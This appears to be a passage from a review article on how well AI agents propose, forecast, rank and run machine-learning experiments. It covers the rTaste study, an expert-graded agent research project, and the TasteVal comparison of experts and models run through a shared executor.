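Learning from execution does not always narrow the range of ideas so badly. Si and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, in which a model reads earlier ideas and their scores, combines those that beat the existing method, and also proposes new ones unlike those already tried. Within ten rounds, the search raised the best accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the text task, the best idea cut the time needed to reach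 a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though people competing on a public leaderboard had cut it to 2.1 minutes.

This kind of search can benefit from one excellent idea even if the others are bad. GPT-5's new algorithms for the text task had an average loss of 3.894, much worse than the 3.254 for its changes to existing settings. But its best algorithm reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 from its best change of settings. The search used stronger models than the reward training did, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable. Simple ideas also sometimes work best. The 69.4% result came from carefully tuning a simpler version of the existing training method.

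### rTaste: a threshold set in advance

Art Kanke of the University of Minnesota gave agents more freedom in *rTaste*. They received seven recent NLP papers with their code and chose their own questions to investigate. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each proposed five small experiments per paper working alone and five more working as a team. One set is missing because a provider refused the request, leaving 415 experiments.

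Each plan had to name one number the experiment would produce and a threshold for it. The agent then gave the probability that the result would pass the threshold and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. It could not change the threshold after seeing the result.

An experiment can miss its threshold and still support its hypothesis. On one paper, four agents tested whether a language model's own mistakes disrupt its output more than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 points and missed. Model reviewers found that all four results supported the hypothesis. Of all the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, the reviewers found half informative, mostly as evidence against their hypotheses.

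#### The rerun and the auditors

Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol ran each experiment in a new session, with one GPU for at most 45 minutes. The model received the paper and one plan, but not the forecasts or rankings. If it failed, the other model tried.

Kanke then deleted the executor's results and reran its code on a new machine. The rerun led to the same conclusion about the threshold in 403 of 407 cases. Rerunning the code exposes results that it can't reproduce, but usually misses programming mistakes because they produce the same wrong number again.

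Three model auditors, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, looked for such mistakes. They read the plan, the executor's notes and files, and the output of the rerun. An experiment counts as sound if most auditors found it faithful to the plan and most found its evidence valid. It counts as valuable if their median rating is at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It counts as new if two models searched the literature before the run and neither found close earlier work.

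| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 |
| Gave a result in the rerun | 412 |
| Sound | 369 |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 |
| Also went beyond the paper in a way that was not obvious | 73 |

Almost every experiment in *rTaste* ran, whereas CodeScientist completed fewer than half of its original runs. The agents in *rTaste* knew the time and hardware limits before they wrote their plans, and each plan had to be detailed enough for a separate executor to follow. The executors were also newer and stronger than CodeScientist's. Under these conditions, the proposals hardly differ in feasibility.

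The executor may still have affected quality. The auditors found that 18% of the experiments run by Claude Opus 5.5 were unsound, compared with 3% of those run by GPT-6.1 Sol.

Many experiments were new mainly because the papers were only weeks old. To identify obvious proposals, Kanke had each model read a paper and list ten follow-up experiments. Of the 415 proposals, 44% matched an experiment on these lists. An agent may therefore be more useful for checking a new paper and running obvious follow-ups than for finding a new research direction.

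### How good the forecasts were

*rTaste* measures forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an agent gives an experiment a 70% chance of passing, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

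| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on the other six papers | 0.240 |
| The agent that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 0.198 |
| Average forecast of all six models | 0.179 |

The agents' forecasts were clearly better than forecasts based on the pass rate on the other papers. Some of this advantage could come from noticing how strict a threshold is. GPT-6 Astra often set demanding thresholds and passed 20% of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 55%. A forecaster who knew only each model's pass rate would have scored about 0.218, achieving almost half of the agents' improvement.

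The fresh copy read only the paper and the five plans. The proposing agent could also read the code and search the literature, but its forecasts were not measurably more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.021 in the agent's favour to 0.009 in the copy's. This may be partly because the plans had to be so complete that the agent knew little beyond what was in them. The result suggests that a laboratory can get an equally good forecast by showing the plan to another copy of the model, and a slightly better one by averaging several models.

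### Choosing the best of five

After the runs, the auditors ranked each set of five experiments by research value. The agent's top choice matched the auditors' top choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the agent had written first, with a confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

In 47% of sets, the agent gave its top rank to the experiment it had written first. Agents also tended to write obvious experiments first, as 61% of the first experiments matched one of the lists of follow-ups, compared with 35% of the fifth. The ranking may therefore mostly reflect the order in which the agent thought of the experiments. Its top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

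The agents knew that all five experiments would run, so their rankings did not affect which ones ran. They might have ranked the experiments more carefully if only their first choice could run. But a single agent proposed and ran five experiments for about $15, and at that price a laboratory can usually run them all. It needs good judgment more when it decides which result deserves a larger and more expensive study.

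#### What the auditors can't settle

The auditors saw the results before they judged an experiment's value. They tended to give a higher rank to experiments that passed their thresholds, mostly because the evidence was clearer. The agents' first choices also passed more often than their last choices (47% versus 29%). Some of the agreement between agents and auditors could therefore come from the agents predicting which experiments would pass, rather than knowing which questions matter most.

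Raters can reasonably use the results when judging how much a finished experiment contributed. To measure how well proposals can be judged before they are run, though, the study would also need raters who saw only the plans. Si and colleagues' earlier study had separate ratings from before and after people carried out the ideas.

The auditors also share some of the agents' preferences. Two of the three auditing models had proposed experiments, and the same two had run all of the experiments. Agents' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of other models. Human researchers might have preferred different experiments, and nobody has checked how often they would agree that an experiment was valuable.

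Some evidence suggests that the auditors can find faults. Kanke had another model insert a mistake into copies of ten experiments from the first paper. By majority verdict, the auditors caught eight of the ten, with no false alarms on the originals. However, they agreed poorly on whether individual experiments were faithful to their plans, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.09 and 0.32 for each pair of auditors. Kappa can be low when nearly every experiment gets the same verdict, as happened here, but such poor agreement still gives little confidence in any one label.

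TASTE, from Anthropic, has researchers' preferences but no results, while Kanke released all 415 experiments with their forecasts and results. Another team could have researchers rank some of Kanke's plans without seeing the results, then test whether the researchers choose better than the agents did.

### Authors grade agents' answers to their own questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had human experts judge whole projects. They took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer each question and write its own paper without seeing the original. It had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits.

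One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the other a 1, both rejections.

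The agents' proposals were not the main problem. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the programming, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical faults they ran into. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The projects went wrong when the agents had to interpret the early results. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect falling accuracy, then argued that nothing inside the model could improve on existing methods. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Another, David Africa, said the personality agent's hypotheses "grew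 narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

These cases give reason to be cautious about grading proposals by an agent's results. If an agent drops a good hypothesis after a weak test, the proposal will count as a failure. In both projects, experts liked the starting ideas and rejected the final papers, but the rejections don't prove that the experts were wrong about the ideas.

A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts about 15 times across the two projects and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the authors, including that the data was hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, which did not fix the projects. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

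Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders were coauthors of the study, had already found their own answers, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and released the reviews for others to check. They also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a dataset with real changes over time, but it ran experiments that were too small and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

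### Experts and models with the same executor

When a model and an expert each run their own experiments, the better result may come from better code rather than better ideas. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by having Claude Opus 4.8 run everyone's experiments from written descriptions. If a description left out something important, Claude marked the experiment as failed and explained what was missing.

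The 24 experts worked on eight machine-learning tasks, with at least two people on each. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Experts and models had 40 hours of computing time on one GPU. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for judging the models.

The main measure compares the computing time that experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay. The comparison is fairly strict on the models, because the standard was the best of two or more human attempts, while each model's result was an average over six.

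Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the original authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84. The confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78, so the model may have been about as efficient as the best experts. Its poor papers therefore probably don't mean that it can't design experiments at all. On TasteVal, a model works on a set problem and can see its score, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

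Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much that score helps by hiding it on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops are not statistically significant. The comparison with the experts was also unequal, because they had been able to see their scores. Without the score, both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it expected to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

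Most of the models' successful final submissions combined known methods. A model with web search classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' final submissions were similar: 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one GPU may leave little room for inventing new methods.

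Experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Repeating experiments matters even more when an agent runs hundreds of proposals, because some will score well by luck. Repeating the best few before starting a larger study would remove many of these false successes with a small fraction of the compute used for the original runs.
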